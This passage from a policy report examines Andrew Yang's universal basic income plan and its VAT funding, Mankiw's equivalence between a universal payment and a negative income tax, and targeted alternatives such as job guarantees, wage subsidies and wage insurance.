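In 2018 Yang counted all of the first $500 billion toward the plan's funding, which made it "25 percent paid for" before it started. Adding the VAT brought his total to about 65 percent. He expected further savings on public services because people with a steady income would be less likely to end up in an emergency room, in jail or on the street.

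Yang's campaign cited a projection by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning research group, that a basic income of $12,000 a year would make the economy permanently 12.56 to 13.10 percent larger, or about $2.5 trillion larger by 2025, and bring 4.5 to 4.7 million people into the labour force. The campaign gave the example of a Missouri town with 5,000 eligible residents, where the dividend would bring in $60 million a year. It said residents would spend most of the money locally, which would support new jobs and businesses.

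The last source of funding was a group of smaller taxes. Yang would have removed the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax, taxed financial transactions, and ended the favourable tax treatment of capital gains and carried interest, which is the share of a fund's profits paid to its managers. He would also have put part of the revenue from a new carbon fee toward the dividend.

The VAT would have exempted groceries and clothing. The campaign calculated that even if firms passed the whole tax on to customers, a person would have to buy $120,000 worth of taxed goods a year before the tax cancelled out the dividend ($12,000 divided by 10 percent). Someone who spent a third of their budget on groceries and clothing would break even at $180,000 in total spending. The calculation does not apply to people who kept their existing benefits, because they would have paid the VAT without receiving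 the dividend.

Yang did not expect the dividend to cause much inflation. His campaign argued that the government would be moving money around rather than creating it, and that competition would stop firms from raising prices too far. He thought prices were rising mainly in housing, education and health care, because automation had not reached those industries.

### Why a VAT

Yang preferred a VAT to a higher income tax because, as his campaign wrote, "you cannot collect income tax from robots or software". A self-driving truck company might employ few people, so there would be few wages to tax. He told the Carnegie Council that taxing profits would not work well either, because large technology companies could report their profits in Ireland and small ones often had no profits until a bigger firm bought them. A VAT applies to each transaction, so Amazon would owe it even in a quarter when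 it reported no profit.

This is a good argument about avoidance, because a VAT depends on where the customer lives and not on how the seller arranges its accounts. But Yang often described the VAT as if it targeted certain companies. In My Central Oregon's *Andrew Yang*, a report on a television interview with George Stephanopoulos, he said it "would fall on the Amazons of the world". In GZERO Media's *Andrew Yang Shows His Work*, he called it a tax "on the companies that benefit most from automation". A VAT charges a barber and a fully automated warehouse the same rate. Customers would also bear some of the tax, and the campaign conceded that prices would probably rise on many goods.

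### Why everyone

Yang gave two main reasons for paying rich and poor alike. If everyone gets the money, nobody needs to be ashamed of taking it. And because the payment doesn't shrink as people earn more, nobody has a reason to keep their income low to qualify. The second reason doesn't apply to people who chose to keep their means-tested benefits, since they would still lose those benefits as their earnings rose.

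Yang also argued that a universal payment would be cheap to run because no one would have to check incomes. Rich people would get the $12,000 too, but the campaign expected them to pay more than that in VAT. He said workers with a guaranteed income could refuse bad pay or an abusive boss, so employers would have to offer more for unpleasant jobs. Teaching or art might attract people willing to accept a bit less.

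The word "dividend" was part of Yang's argument, which compared citizens to shareholders. He said people call it good management when a company pays a dividend, and that the country's owners should likewise receive some of its wealth. He denied that the plan was socialism, since the government would not take over any companies, and argued that markets need customers with money to spend. He also presented the idea as an old American one. According to his campaign, Nixon's plan died in the Senate because Democrats wanted a higher minimum income. This account leaves out the conservatives who opposed the plan for other reasons.

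### Work, and the size of the payment

In response to the concern that people would stop working, Yang said that trials of cash payments had found shorter hours only among new mothers and teenagers who stayed in school. He also argued that people would still want a job because $1,000 a month, which he equated to $6 an hour, was not enough to prosper on. Jacobson reported, though, that the campaign also counted shorter hours as a benefit if people used the time to volunteer or look after relatives.

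This is hard to reconcile with the forecast. If a third of workers lost their jobs and could not find others, many of them would have $12,000 a year and little other income. Stephanie Sy, who interviewed Yang for the Carnegie Council, made a similar point, that a monthly payment does nothing about the shrinking number of jobs. Yang replied that UBI was a huge part of the solution but only one part. He hoped it would let people redefine work as something other than a means of survival, and he wanted the government to judge the country by measures such as mental health and children's success instead of GDP.

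In effect, Yang combined Robert Theobald's forecast that jobs would disappear with a payment closer to Friedman's, which recipients were supposed to supplement by working.

### Why not retraining

Yang thought that retraining, the usual response to job losses, sounded great but had a poor record. His campaign cited Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for displaced manufacturing workers, in which only 37 percent of participants were working in the field they had retrained for. It also cited Michigan's No Worker Left Behind programme, where a third of participants were still unemployed afterwards, compared with 40 percent of similar people who had not enrolled.

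These numbers are discouraging, but they don't show that training was useless. The first figure counts a laid-off machinist who retrains as an electrician and then finds work as a mechanic as a failure. The second implies that the programme left about seven fewer people in every hundred unemployed, if the two groups were otherwise alike. But people who sign up for a course may be keener to find work, in which case the true effect was smaller. Yang was probably right that the benefit was modest, but his own figures don't support calling the training "essentially entirely ineffective", as he did in 2018.

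Yang's stronger objections to retraining are practical. Many of the workers most at risk were middle-aged and some were in poor health, so employers would often prefer someone younger. About half of the Michigan workers who left the workforce between 2003 and 2013 went on disability benefits. A job might change or disappear while someone was still training for it. Officials would also have to decide who deserved retraining, and Yang asked whether this would include shop workers when a mall closes. A payment to every adult avoids that decision, because the government does not need to know why a person lost their job.

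### What Yang has proposed since 2020

In November 2021, after losing the nomination, Yang presented the plan at a conference held by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He kept the $1,000 a month and the VAT, which he now called "impossible to wriggle out of". Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) also reports a new argument he drew from the pandemic. Congress had authorised $46.5 billion to help tenants, but eight months later 89 percent of it had not reached anyone. Meanwhile, Yang said, families had spent their stimulus cheques on food, fuel, school supplies and housing. This supports simple cash payments more than universal ones, because the stimulus payments shrank for people with higher incomes and the government still sent them out quickly by using tax records.

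By 2026 Yang was saying that the job losses had begun. In Prof G Markets' *The AI Job Crisis Andrew Yang Saw Coming* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled a chief executive who planned to dismiss 15 percent of the company's workers that year, another 20 percent two years later and 20 percent more two years after that. If each cut applied to the remaining workers, about 54 percent of the staff would be left. Yang said that perhaps a dozen executives had told him similar things. Plans described over dinner are weak evidence, and co-host Scott Galloway objected that unemployment was still only about 4 percent. Yang now put the success rate of retraining at 0 to 15 percent. He supported a negative income tax as well as a UBI, although an NIT would give up the equal payment to rich and poor that he had defended in 2020.

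Yang's ideas about tax changed more. "We should actually try to stop taxing labor," he said on CNBC, as reported in *Fortune* by Angelo (2026) in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*. He wanted to tax AI instead, arguing that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so the government should stop penalising firms for hiring people. In Hard Fork's *Tim Cook's Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* (2026), he called for taxing AI and distributing the gains "as quickly and broadly" as possible.

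Yang's proposal to tax AI departs from his 2020 plan, which included a VAT. A VAT is partly a tax on labour and does not make machines or software more expensive for firms, whereas a tax on AI would give them a reason to keep workers. In 2020 Yang wanted the public to share in the money made from automation, and by 2026 he also wanted to influence whether firms automate.

Replacing taxes on labour would take a lot of revenue. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than the headline cost of the Freedom Dividend. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested ending income tax only for people earning less than $100,000, who paid about 15 percent of the total, or roughly $390 billion.

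It is also unclear what a tax on AI would apply to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a 3 percent tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Zak Kidd, the founder of a technology firm called AskHumans, told Angelo that it is hard to separate the AI's part in office work from the person's. He would tax the tasks that humanoid robots take over from people. In his example, a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot could pay a tax on each task and still save money.

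Yang has also looked to private companies for help with the effects of AI. According to *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI* (Herrera, 2026), he expects AI to push down wages and sees an opportunity for companies that lower the cost of living, such as his own mobile phone company, Noble Mobile, which gives customers money back.

In August 2026 Yang proposed $15,000 for families as a response to AI, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026). Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so $15,000 buys about what $12,000 did when he was a candidate. The larger change is that the money would go to families instead of individual adults. If each family received one payment a year, a single parent would get about the same as under the Freedom Dividend after inflation, but a couple would get about half as much,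 since the old plan would have paid them $24,000 together. Paying by family would also require the government to decide who counts as a family, a problem the designers of the negative income tax faced in the 1960s.

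## The economists' case for a universal payment financed by a value-added tax

Some support for Andrew Yang's plan came from economists who said little about robots. The best known was Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist and textbook author who had advised President George W. Bush. In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, Mankiw (2019) assumed that the government would redistribute more money, without arguing that it should, and asked how to do it well. He concluded that paying everyone is no more wasteful than paying only the poor, and that taxing consumption is a better way to raise the money than taxing income or wealth.

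### Two plans with the same result

Mankiw asked his readers to choose between two plans, each of which collects as much as it pays out.

- Plan A pays $1,000 a month to people with no income and withdraws 20 cents of it for every dollar they earn. A 20 percent tax on income above $60,000 a year pays for it.
- Plan B pays $1,000 a month to everyone. A 20 percent tax on all income pays for it.

Over 90 percent of the Harvard undergraduates he asked preferred plan A. They liked that it sends money to the people who need it most, requires a smaller tax increase and taxes only people with high incomes. Plan B seemed crazy to them, because it would send money to Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos and raise everyone's taxes to pay for it.

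The table shows what people would receive and pay in a year. Three of the rows are Mankiw's, and York added the $30,000 row in *Illustrating How a UBI and Means-Tested Transfers Can Be Equivalent*.

| Income | Plan A payment | Plan A tax | Plan B payment | Plan B tax | Net payment, either plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
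| $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $160,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The students were right that plan B involves more money. It pays these four people $48,000, while plan A pays them $18,000. But the people who receive the extra $30,000 pay it back in tax.

The plans match because a tax exemption can be worth as much as a cheque. Under plan A, the person earning $160,000 pays no tax on the first $60,000, which saves them $12,000. Plan B taxes that $60,000 and sends them $12,000 instead. Under both plans, the net transfer to someone with income Y is therefore G − tY, where the guarantee G is $12,000 and the tax rate t is 20 percent.

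Both plans would also give people the same financial incentive to work. Anyone who earns another dollar keeps 80 cents of it under either plan, whether the other 20 cents is lost to a tax or to a reduction in benefits. The result therefore holds even if people's earnings change.

Mankiw thought that anyone who likes the means-tested plan A should also like the universal plan B, because both leave everyone with the same income after taxes and payments. He considered plan B easier to run, since nobody has to check who qualifies. Plan A's taxes are lower and more progressive even though the outcome is the same, so he thought it misleading to describe a country's taxes without the payments they finance.

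Mankiw made this point in 2016, and the tax lawyer Shaviro (2016) remarked in *Greg Mankiw on universal basic income* that people who think carefully about the subject already knew it. Sundstrom (2021) later used it to answer the economist Paul Krugman, who had preferred conditional aid to a payment that also went to the rich.

### Where the two plans part

Chang, Han and Kim (2024), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, proved that a universal basic income and a negative income tax match for any distribution of income under three conditions. Both plans must pay the same amount to a person with no income, the phase-out rate must equal the tax rate, and the budget must balance. The budget balances when the break-even point equals average income. A 20 percent tax would fund $12,000 per person if average income were $60,000, but only $9,000 if it were $45,000.

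Real programmes often break the condition about rates. Suppose plan A withdrew 50 cents per dollar instead of 20. The payment would reach zero at $24,000, so a cashier earning $30,000 would get nothing instead of $6,000. The plan would cost less and people with higher incomes would pay less tax, but anyone earning under $24,000 would keep only half of each extra dollar. Plan B could match this only by taxing the first $24,000 of income at 50 percent and the rest at a lower rate. Few politicians would propose an income tax with its highest rate at the bottom, though a steep phase-out has the same effect. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Mankiw's calculation that a household moving from the bottom fifth of incomes to the middle fifth lost 76 percent of the extra income to taxes and reduced benefits, compared with a rate of 20 percent in both of Mankiw's plans.

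The plans can also differ in when the money arrives. Suppose a clerk who earns $5,000 a month loses the job at the end of June and finds no other that year. The clerk has earned $30,000 and is due a net $6,000 under either plan. Plan B sends $1,000 every month and takes $1,000 in tax during each month of work, so the $6,000 arrives between July and December, when the clerk needs it. If the government settles plan A through the yearly tax return, the money arrives the following spring. Tobin and his co-authors suggested advance payments based on expected income in 1967, but these would require some recipients to pay money back.

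A plan that tests income also misses some people who qualify, because they don't know about the benefit, give up on the forms, or are ashamed to apply. A person whom plan A misses could lose up to $12,000 a year. Plan B avoids this as long as the government knows where to send the money.

Finally, voters may care about the gross figures. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax*, found in experiments that people's judgments of a tax system depend on how it is presented. *Who's in for no strings*, a study of public support for a UBI, argues that opposition comes from the payment being universal and unconditional. In his New York Times column on Yang's plan, Mankiw admitted that everyone's taxes would go up and that this is always hard to sell. He calls the difference between plan A and plan B a matter of framing, but that may not reassure a legislator who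 has to vote for the larger tax.

### A model that compares the two designs

Chang and colleagues also tested the two designs in an Aiyagari model of the American economy, in which each household's earning power rises and falls unpredictably. Households can't buy insurance against a bad year or borrow to get through one, so they save in good years. A government payment acts as insurance, but it also gives them less reason to save and work, and the income tax that funds it lowers the reward for both. When households save less, firms have less equipment for each worker, which pushes wages down.

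The researchers compared each design with an economy that has no taxes or benefits, after everyone has had decades to adjust. In the table, the payment is a share of average income. The welfare change is the percentage change in everyone's consumption that people would, on average, value as much as the plan.

| Design | Tax rate | Payment at zero income | Taxes as share of GDP | Change in welfare |
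|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI like plan B | 20% | 20% | 15.4% | Loss of under 1% |
| NIT like plan A | 20%, with a 20% phase-out | 20% | 3.8% | The same loss |
| Best UBI | 8% | 7–8% | 6.0% | +0.41% |
| Best NIT | 8%, with a phase-out of about 25% | 19.5% | 2.3% | +0.47% |

Each household fares the same under the UBI as under the NIT in the pair modelled on Mankiw's example, as the proof implies, but the NIT moves about a quarter as much money through the budget. Both policies reduce output by about 13 percent, working hours by about 9 percent and the capital stock by 22 percent.

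The best UBI in this model is much smaller than the Freedom Dividend, which would have paid a couple $24,000 a year. Chang and colleagues put the best UBI at 7.2 percent of average income in their summary, but their detailed results imply 7.9 percent. Average household income was $87,864 in 2018, so the lower figure is about $6,300 a year for a household.

The best NIT does slightly better because it concentrates the money on people in their worst years. A household with no income gets more than twice as much as under the best UBI. The payment then shrinks quickly and reaches zero a little below the middle of the income distribution, so an 8 percent tax on income above that point can fund it. The steep phase-out makes working hours fall further, by about 7 percent. But mostly the least productive workers cut back, so output falls by a smaller percentage than hours.

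Ten years before his essay on the two plans, Mankiw had explained the logic of steep phase-outs in *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice* (Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan 2009). The paper showed that high marginal tax rates on low incomes allow the government to pay a large grant to people who can earn very little. Better-paid workers won't cut their hours to claim the grant, because they would lose too much of it. The argument is weaker if low earners mostly decide whether to work, not how many hours. In that case, the paper noted, marginal rates at the bottom should be lower and might even be negative, which would mean a wage subsidy.

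Mankiw was right that two matching plans are equivalent, but a government that can set the phase-out rate separately from the tax rate may find a targeted plan that beats plan B. The advantage comes from the pattern of marginal rates, not from leaving out the rich. A UBI of 19.5 percent of average income, with a tax of about 25 percent up to the break-even point and 8 percent above it, would give everyone the same as the best NIT. Chang and colleagues considered only UBIs with a single tax rate.

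The welfare gain from choosing the best NIT over the best UBI is also tiny, at 0.06 percent of consumption. The NIT's main advantage is its smaller budget, 2.3 percent of GDP against 6.0 percent for the UBI. The value of that saving depends on factors the model leaves out, such as tax evasion, administration and political resistance. Chang and colleagues cite average administrative costs of 1.1 percent of revenue for collecting taxes and about 3 percent of the budget for running social programmes. Applied to the two 20 percent plans, those rates give about 0.17 percent of GDP for collecting the UBI's taxes and 0.16 percent for running the NIT and collecting its smaller tax, so administrative costs give little reason to prefer either plan. In the model, the best UBI would also win more votes than the best NIT, 82 percent against 74 percent, because the NIT's steep phase-out gives less to households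 just below the middle.

The sizes of these payments are much less reliable than the proof. When Chang and colleagues assumed that workers respond less to taxes, the best NIT had a phase-out rate of only 7 percent, lower than the 12 percent tax above the break-even point. When they assumed that bad luck lasts longer, the best UBI needed a 30 percent tax, and both designs raised welfare by 9.2 percent. Their model also has much less inequality than the United States, so it probably understates the benefits of redistribution. Using a simpler model without saving, Mankiw and colleagues found that a nearly flat tax of 48 to 50 percent could be best, with a grant of just over 60 percent of average income per worker. Economists still disagree about whether a flat rate is best. Heathcote and Tsujiyama's *Optimal Income Taxation* (2021) contrasts Friedman and others who favoured one with Emmanuel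 Saez, who argued for higher rates at both ends of the income scale than in the middle.

A fairer test compares a universal payment with the benefits Americans already have. *Rethinking the Welfare State* (Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura, 2023) does this with a model that includes couples, single parents, childcare costs and the rules of American programmes. It first replaces existing benefits, except for health care, with a UBI and keeps the progressive income tax. Even the best payment, about $3,140 a person, lowers average welfare by 1.3 percent. When a single tax rate also replaces the progressive income tax, the best payment is about $4,700 a person and welfare rises by 0.2 percent. The paper calls this version an NIT, but it has the form of Mankiw's plan B, with a payment to every person and one tax rate. Plan B is therefore slightly better than the current system in this model, with a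 payment far below $12,000. Most of the gain comes from the flatter tax, which discourages work less and so leaves more income to pay for the transfers.

### Why economists like a value-added tax

All of these models tax income. Chang and colleagues tax interest and profits along with wages, which is part of the reason households in their model save so much less. A VAT at a constant rate does not reduce the return to saving, so a UBI funded by one should shrink the capital stock by less. Mankiw thought Yang's plan was better than Friedman's negative income tax for this reason. The capital stock would still shrink somewhat, because people with a guaranteed income have less need to save for emergencies.

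In *Raising Revenue with a Progressive Value-Added Tax* (2020), William Gale, an economist at the Brookings Institution, proposed a 10 percent VAT with a smaller UBI, worth about $5,200 a year to a family of four. He argued that a VAT does not distort the choice between spending and saving, or many of the business decisions that other taxes distort, such as whether to borrow money or sell shares and whether to pay dividends.

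A VAT is also hard to evade. If a shop hides its sales, the government loses all the tax on them under a retail sales tax, but under a VAT the shop's suppliers have already paid most of it. Still, about 11 percent of the VAT owed in the European Union in 2017 went unpaid, ranging from under 1 percent in Cyprus to over 35 percent in Romania. A good part of this was carousel fraud, in which a firm imports goods without paying VAT, charges VAT when it sells them and disappears with the money. Gale expected less evasion in the United States because the country trades less and has stricter borders, and because his tax would have one rate and few exemptions.

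Yang's version of the tax exempted groceries and clothing, while Gale would tax food. Rich families spend more dollars on food than poor families do, so exempting it gives them a larger tax cut, whereas an equal cash payment gives everyone the same amount. Exemptions also lead to odd rules. Britain charges no VAT on plain biscuits but the full rate on chocolate-covered ones.

A less obvious advantage of a new VAT is that it also taxes existing wealth, by reducing what that wealth can buy. Owners can't avoid this loss by saving less, because they have already saved, and the government doesn't have to value their shares. Gale estimated that a 10 percent VAT would eventually collect about $3.8 trillion this way, in present value.

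This part of the tax avoids distorting people's decisions only if it is unexpected and happens once. If Congress announced the VAT a year ahead, people would rush to buy cars and furniture first. If savers expected the rate to keep rising, they would have a reason to spend sooner, and the tax would no longer be neutral towards saving. Gale's version would leave out existing houses, which make up most of many families' wealth.

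A VAT still reduces the reward for work, and Gale says it is no better than an income or payroll tax in this respect. In the long run, it may have to tax wages more heavily. Once people have spent the wealth they had when the tax began, a VAT falls on wages and unusually high profits but not on the ordinary return to saving, so workers will have to make up most of the missing revenue.

### The spendthrift, the saver and the wealth tax

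Mankiw argued for taxing consumption by comparing two imaginary chief executives who each earn $10 million a year. Sam Spendthrift buys Ferraris and fine wine, flies on a private jet, and gives money to politicians in the hope of becoming an ambassador. Frank Frugal lives modestly, invests in start-ups, and plans to leave some of his fortune to his family and most of it to his old university for financial aid. Mankiw saw a case for taxing them equally, but he would rather tax Frank less because Frank's saving benefits his relatives and future students and adds to the capital that makes other people's work more productive and better paid.

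*Yang vs. Warren* (Mankiw 2019) compares Yang's plan with the wealth tax that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in the same primary. Warren wanted to charge households 2 percent a year on wealth above $50 million and 3 percent above $1 billion. Suppose Sam and Frank each earn $10 million a year, leaving aside income tax and investment returns. Sam spends all of it, and Frank spends $1 million and saves the rest. After ten years, Frank has $90 million and owes $800,000 a year under Warren's tax, while Sam owes nothing. Under a 10 percent VAT, Sam pays about $909,000 a year and Frank about $91,000.

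Mankiw's practical objections to the wealth tax are probably stronger than the story. Tax officials would have to estimate what the singer Rihanna's songs will earn decades from now, and what a family firm's reputation is worth when nobody has tried to buy the firm. Rich families would also rearrange their affairs to reduce the tax. A married couple would share one $50 million exemption, while unmarried people would get one each, so a divorce could save a couple $1 million a year. If they also gave $50 million to each of three adult children, the family could exempt $250 million.

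Mankiw's story considers only executives. Warren's tax would take nothing from a cashier, while a VAT would raise the cashier's cost of living, leaving the cashier better off only if the universal payment more than covered the increase. Sam's spending in the story includes a private jet and political ambitions, but a VAT would miss some of it, since he pays no American VAT on a holiday in France or a donation to a candidate. A large fortune also gives its owner security and influence even if he never spends it, which is one reason Warren's supporters wanted to tax it directly.

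Gale's estimate of what the VAT would collect from existing wealth is almost the same as the $3.75 trillion that Warren's campaign expected from ten years of the wealth tax. But the richest 0.1 percent of households would bear about 21 percent of the VAT's charge on existing wealth, compared with nearly all of Warren's tax. He therefore wanted a VAT in addition to higher taxes on the rich, and thought it wrong to ask the middle class to pay a VAT without them.

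### From plan B to the Freedom Dividend

Yang's plan differs from plan B, though Mankiw moved from one to the other in a few sentences. Plan B uses an income tax, while Yang's plan uses a VAT. To leave workers with 80 cents of each dollar, as plan B does, a VAT would have to be 25 percent, assuming that prices rise by the full amount of the tax and people spend everything they have. The payment would have to be $15,000 to match plan B's, because recipients pay the VAT when they spend it. Yang proposed a 10 percent VAT and a $12,000 payment, so he needed other sources for much of the money.

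The larger difference is that Yang made people choose between the dividend and certain benefits. Under plan B, two people with no earnings always receive the same net payment. Under Yang's plan, someone who kept larger benefits would gain nothing and still pay the VAT. If they bought $500 of taxed goods a month, the VAT would cost them up to $50 a month, unless Congress raised benefits to match prices, as Gale proposed. Their benefits would also still phase out as their income rose, so people would face different marginal tax rates, whereas plan B gives everyone the same rate. Mankiw wrote in his column that lower-income families would get back more than they paid in tax. This is true of families who take the dividend, but it can't be inferred from his two plans for families who keep their benefits instead.

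The two plans also ignore everything about people except their income. A post on Econlib, an economics website, describes a UBI as Friedman's negative income tax "in new packaging", but notes that it drops other tests that most welfare states apply, such as age and whether a person has children to support. Plan A, for example, pays the same $12,000 to a healthy 25-year-old with no earnings and to a 60-year-old who is too ill to work. Some of the students who wanted to target the money may have had such differences in mind, and showing them that plan A equals plan B would not have addressed their concern.

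## The case for targeted help instead

Many people who want a generous safety net oppose a universal payment because two people with the same income can need very different amounts of money. They would give more to people who are old, disabled, raising children or out of work, and little or nothing to everyone else.

### Paying people according to need

American benefits already largely work this way. Hoynes and Rothstein added up the cash benefits and food stamps that households reported receiving in 2016, plus their own estimates of each household's tax credits, leaving out health insurance. They adjusted for household size, since two people sharing a home don't need twice as much as one.

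| Household | Average benefits per person |
|---|---|
| Someone aged 62 or over, no children | $12,600 |
| Someone disabled, no children or elderly people | $8,000 |
| Children | $2,200 |
| None of these | $500 |

If the government scrapped these programmes and divided the money equally, much of it would move from elderly and disabled people to younger people without disabilities, and from low earners to higher earners. The average household with a member over 65 received $17,400 in Social Security and $12,900 worth of health cover. Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that if a UBI replaced both, the average senior's benefits would fall by more than a third.

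Yang would have kept Social Security and Medicare, so his plan avoids that loss. But a flat payment fits some families badly. In 2017, $12,000 per adult, with no other income, would have brought a single adult almost to the poverty line and lifted a couple above it. A lone parent would have been further below the line, because the plan paid nothing for children.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 cannot work. With $1.2 million a year, it can give every adult $1,200, which nobody can live on, or give the 100 who cannot work $12,000 each. Economists call the second approach tagging, because it relies on a trait that officials can observe and people can't easily change. Guaranteeing everyone $12,000 might lead some of the other 900 to work less, but tagging does little to discourage work because they don't qualify.

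Targeting aid by traits such as age, disability or having children misses some people, though. Hoynes and Rothstein found that half of households without children, elderly or disabled members received less than $250 a person in benefits, even among those with no earnings. Other people qualify but never claim. Only about half of eligible families took up AFDC, the old cash welfare programme, partly because of the shame attached to it. A UBI would reach nearly all of these people, so the case for targeting depends on the government doing it better than it has so far.

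### Greenstein's warning about replacement

Robert Greenstein, who founded the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a liberal research group, argued in the CBPP commentary *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive* (2016, updated 2019) that a UBI would probably make poverty worse.

He argued that paying every American $10,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion, close to everything the federal government collected in taxes. He didn't believe voters would accept tax increases on that scale, especially when Social Security and Medicare already needed more money. A UBI could therefore pass only with conservative votes, and its conservative supporters generally wanted it to replace programmes for the poor. Money that now goes to the poorest two-fifths of the population would then be spread over everyone, redistributing income upwards.

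Greenstein cited a calculation by Ed Dolan, an economist who favours a UBI, that abolishing every means-tested programme outside health care would pay for a UBI of only $1,582 a person. The abolished programmes would include food stamps, school lunches and college grants. A lone parent with two children would receive $4,746. In 2017, the earned income tax credit alone was worth over $5,500 to such a parent earning $18,000, so the family would be worse off even before counting the loss of its food stamps. Savings on administration would not close the gap, because the main means-tested programmes spend only 1 to 9 percent of their budgets on it.

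Greenstein disputed the claim, often made by supporters of universal benefits, that programmes for the poor do badly in politics. He pointed out that food stamps, Medicaid and the earned income tax credit had all grown a lot since 1980. Over the same period, Congress raised the retirement age for Social Security from 65 to 67, which cut benefits by 14 percent. The safety net lifted 5 percent of otherwise poor Americans out of poverty in 1967 and 44 percent in 2017. He wanted to continue this approach with a child tax credit that reaches the poorest families in full, larger food stamp benefits, a higher minimum wage and more help with rent and childcare.

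The weakest part of this argument is the political forecast. Greenstein doubted that Congress would ever send several thousand dollars in cash to working-age people without jobs. In 2021 it sent most adults $1,400, whether or not they worked, although only once and during a pandemic. His objection also applies less to Yang, who would have let people keep their benefits. One of Greenstein's own figures is a reason to doubt that targeted help would be enough against automation, since fewer than 30 percent of jobless Americans were receiving unemployment benefits.

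### Krugman's criticism of Yang

In April 2021, when Yang was running for mayor of New York, Krugman argued in *Do the math* that Yang was wrong about both the problem and the solution. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per worker would be rising fast. Instead, productivity had grown unusually slowly since 2005, and hardly at all in manufacturing over the previous decade.

Krugman's second objection was that the Freedom Dividend was both too expensive and too small. The $1,400 payments had cost $411 billion, and the dividend would cost more than eight times as much every year. Yet the median full-time worker earned about $1,000 a week, so the dividend would replace less than a quarter of their pay if they lost their job. Noahpinion's *Andrew Yang's ideas are better than you think* quotes Krugman as calling a monthly cheque for everyone "just too poorly focused on the real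 problems". He preferred conditional aid, with generous help for the unemployed and for families with children.

Sundstrom replied that the $3 trillion figure is misleading, because the taxes that pay for a UBI take the money back from the rich. He estimated that $12,000 is about a sixth of average income per adult, so a flat tax of a sixth of all income would pay for the UBI. Anyone earning more than about $72,000 would pay more of this tax than they received. A means-tested programme with the same effect on everyone's income might cost only about $750 billion.

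This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, but not to the complaint that the payment is too small. Sundstrom treated "conditional aid" as aid that depends on income, whereas Krugman wanted it to depend on whether people had lost a job or had children to support. These conditions can lead to very different results. About 10 million Americans were unemployed in April 2021, and $750 billion divided among them would have been $75,000 each, well above the median full-time wage. The comparison is unfair to the UBI, since many poor people are not unemployed, but it shows how much more a government could do for people who lose their jobs if it concentrated on them.

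Sundstrom also assumed that nobody would earn less because of the tax. The means-tested version has the same problem, but a programme for a much smaller group could avoid it.

Krugman was not against universal benefits in general. In a newsletter, Krugman (2019) described a trade-off between dignity and cost. People don't have to prove they are poor to get Medicare, and means-testing it would save little because few old people are rich enough to do without it, but most recipients of a UBI would not need it. He allowed that a UBI might be worth the cost if there were mass technological unemployment. In 2021 he added that large payments funded by taxes on wealth and capital income might make sense if robots were taking all the good jobs.

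Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, agreed that the Freedom Dividend was unworkable but thought Krugman was judging cash by the wrong standard. Smith saw cash as a cushion that helps people pay a parking fine, deal with a medical emergency or get to the end of the month, which a much smaller payment can do. By then Yang was himself proposing a smaller, targeted payment of $2,000 a year to the 500,000 New Yorkers in greatest need, at a cost of $1 billion. Smith also thought the automation argument worked against Yang, since people whom machines had made unemployable would need far more than the Freedom Dividend's $1,000 a month.

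### Guaranteeing a job

Steven Fazzari, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, suggested to Jacobson that the government might do better to guarantee jobs, offering paid work to anyone who wants it. Fazzari thought the American Dream was "more about earning a decent standard of living than receiving a government grant". He also argued that the Freedom Dividend would give people much more to spend without adding to the supply of goods and services, whereas a jobs programme would increase both supply and demand.

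A job guarantee also needs no income test, because people with better jobs won't apply. At $15 an hour, a full-time job costs about $30,000 a year in wages. Five million of them would cost about $150 billion a year, plus supervisors, tools and premises.

The difficulties with a job guarantee are mostly practical. Officials would have to find useful work wherever people lived. Demand for the jobs would rise in a recession and fall afterwards, which suits park maintenance better than nursing. If the jobs paid more than local employers did, those firms would have to raise wages or lose staff. Supporters see this as an advantage, but small businesses probably would not. People in guaranteed jobs would have less time to look for other work, and the guarantee would do nothing for people who are too ill to work or who care for a relative full time.

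Automation makes the case for a job guarantee harder to judge. A guaranteed job gives a displaced worker a full wage and something to do, which $1,000 a month does not. But if machines could do the same tasks more cheaply, the government would in effect be paying people a basic income on the condition that they show up for work.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) has a more modest proposal, which would let people who lose their jobs choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service programme. She thinks the main obstacle is health insurance, because Americans who lose their jobs often have to pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

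Other economists would subsidise ordinary jobs. Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, argued that a UBI would be expensive and do little to reduce inequality or increase social mobility. They favoured wage subsidies for low-paid workers, and cash and similar benefits for the neediest. Roger Noll of Stanford told Jacobson that expanding the earned income tax credit was the only reform likely to win enough moderate and conservative votes.

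There is good evidence that the earned income tax credit gets people into work. For a parent of two in 2017, it added 40 cents to each dollar earned until it reached its maximum. Hoynes and Rothstein cite an estimate that an extra $1,000 of credit raised employment among single mothers without a college degree by 7.4 percentage points and cut their poverty rate by 8.4 points. About half of the fall in poverty came from higher earnings. But the credit is very small for workers without children, and a wage subsidy doesn't help people who can't find a job.

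### Wage insurance

Many workers who lose a long-held job eventually find another that pays less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference for a limited time. In the American version, workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade could receive up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. The table applies this to a machinist who used to earn $40,000, ignoring any cap on payments.

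| New job pays | Gap | Insurance pays | Total for the year |
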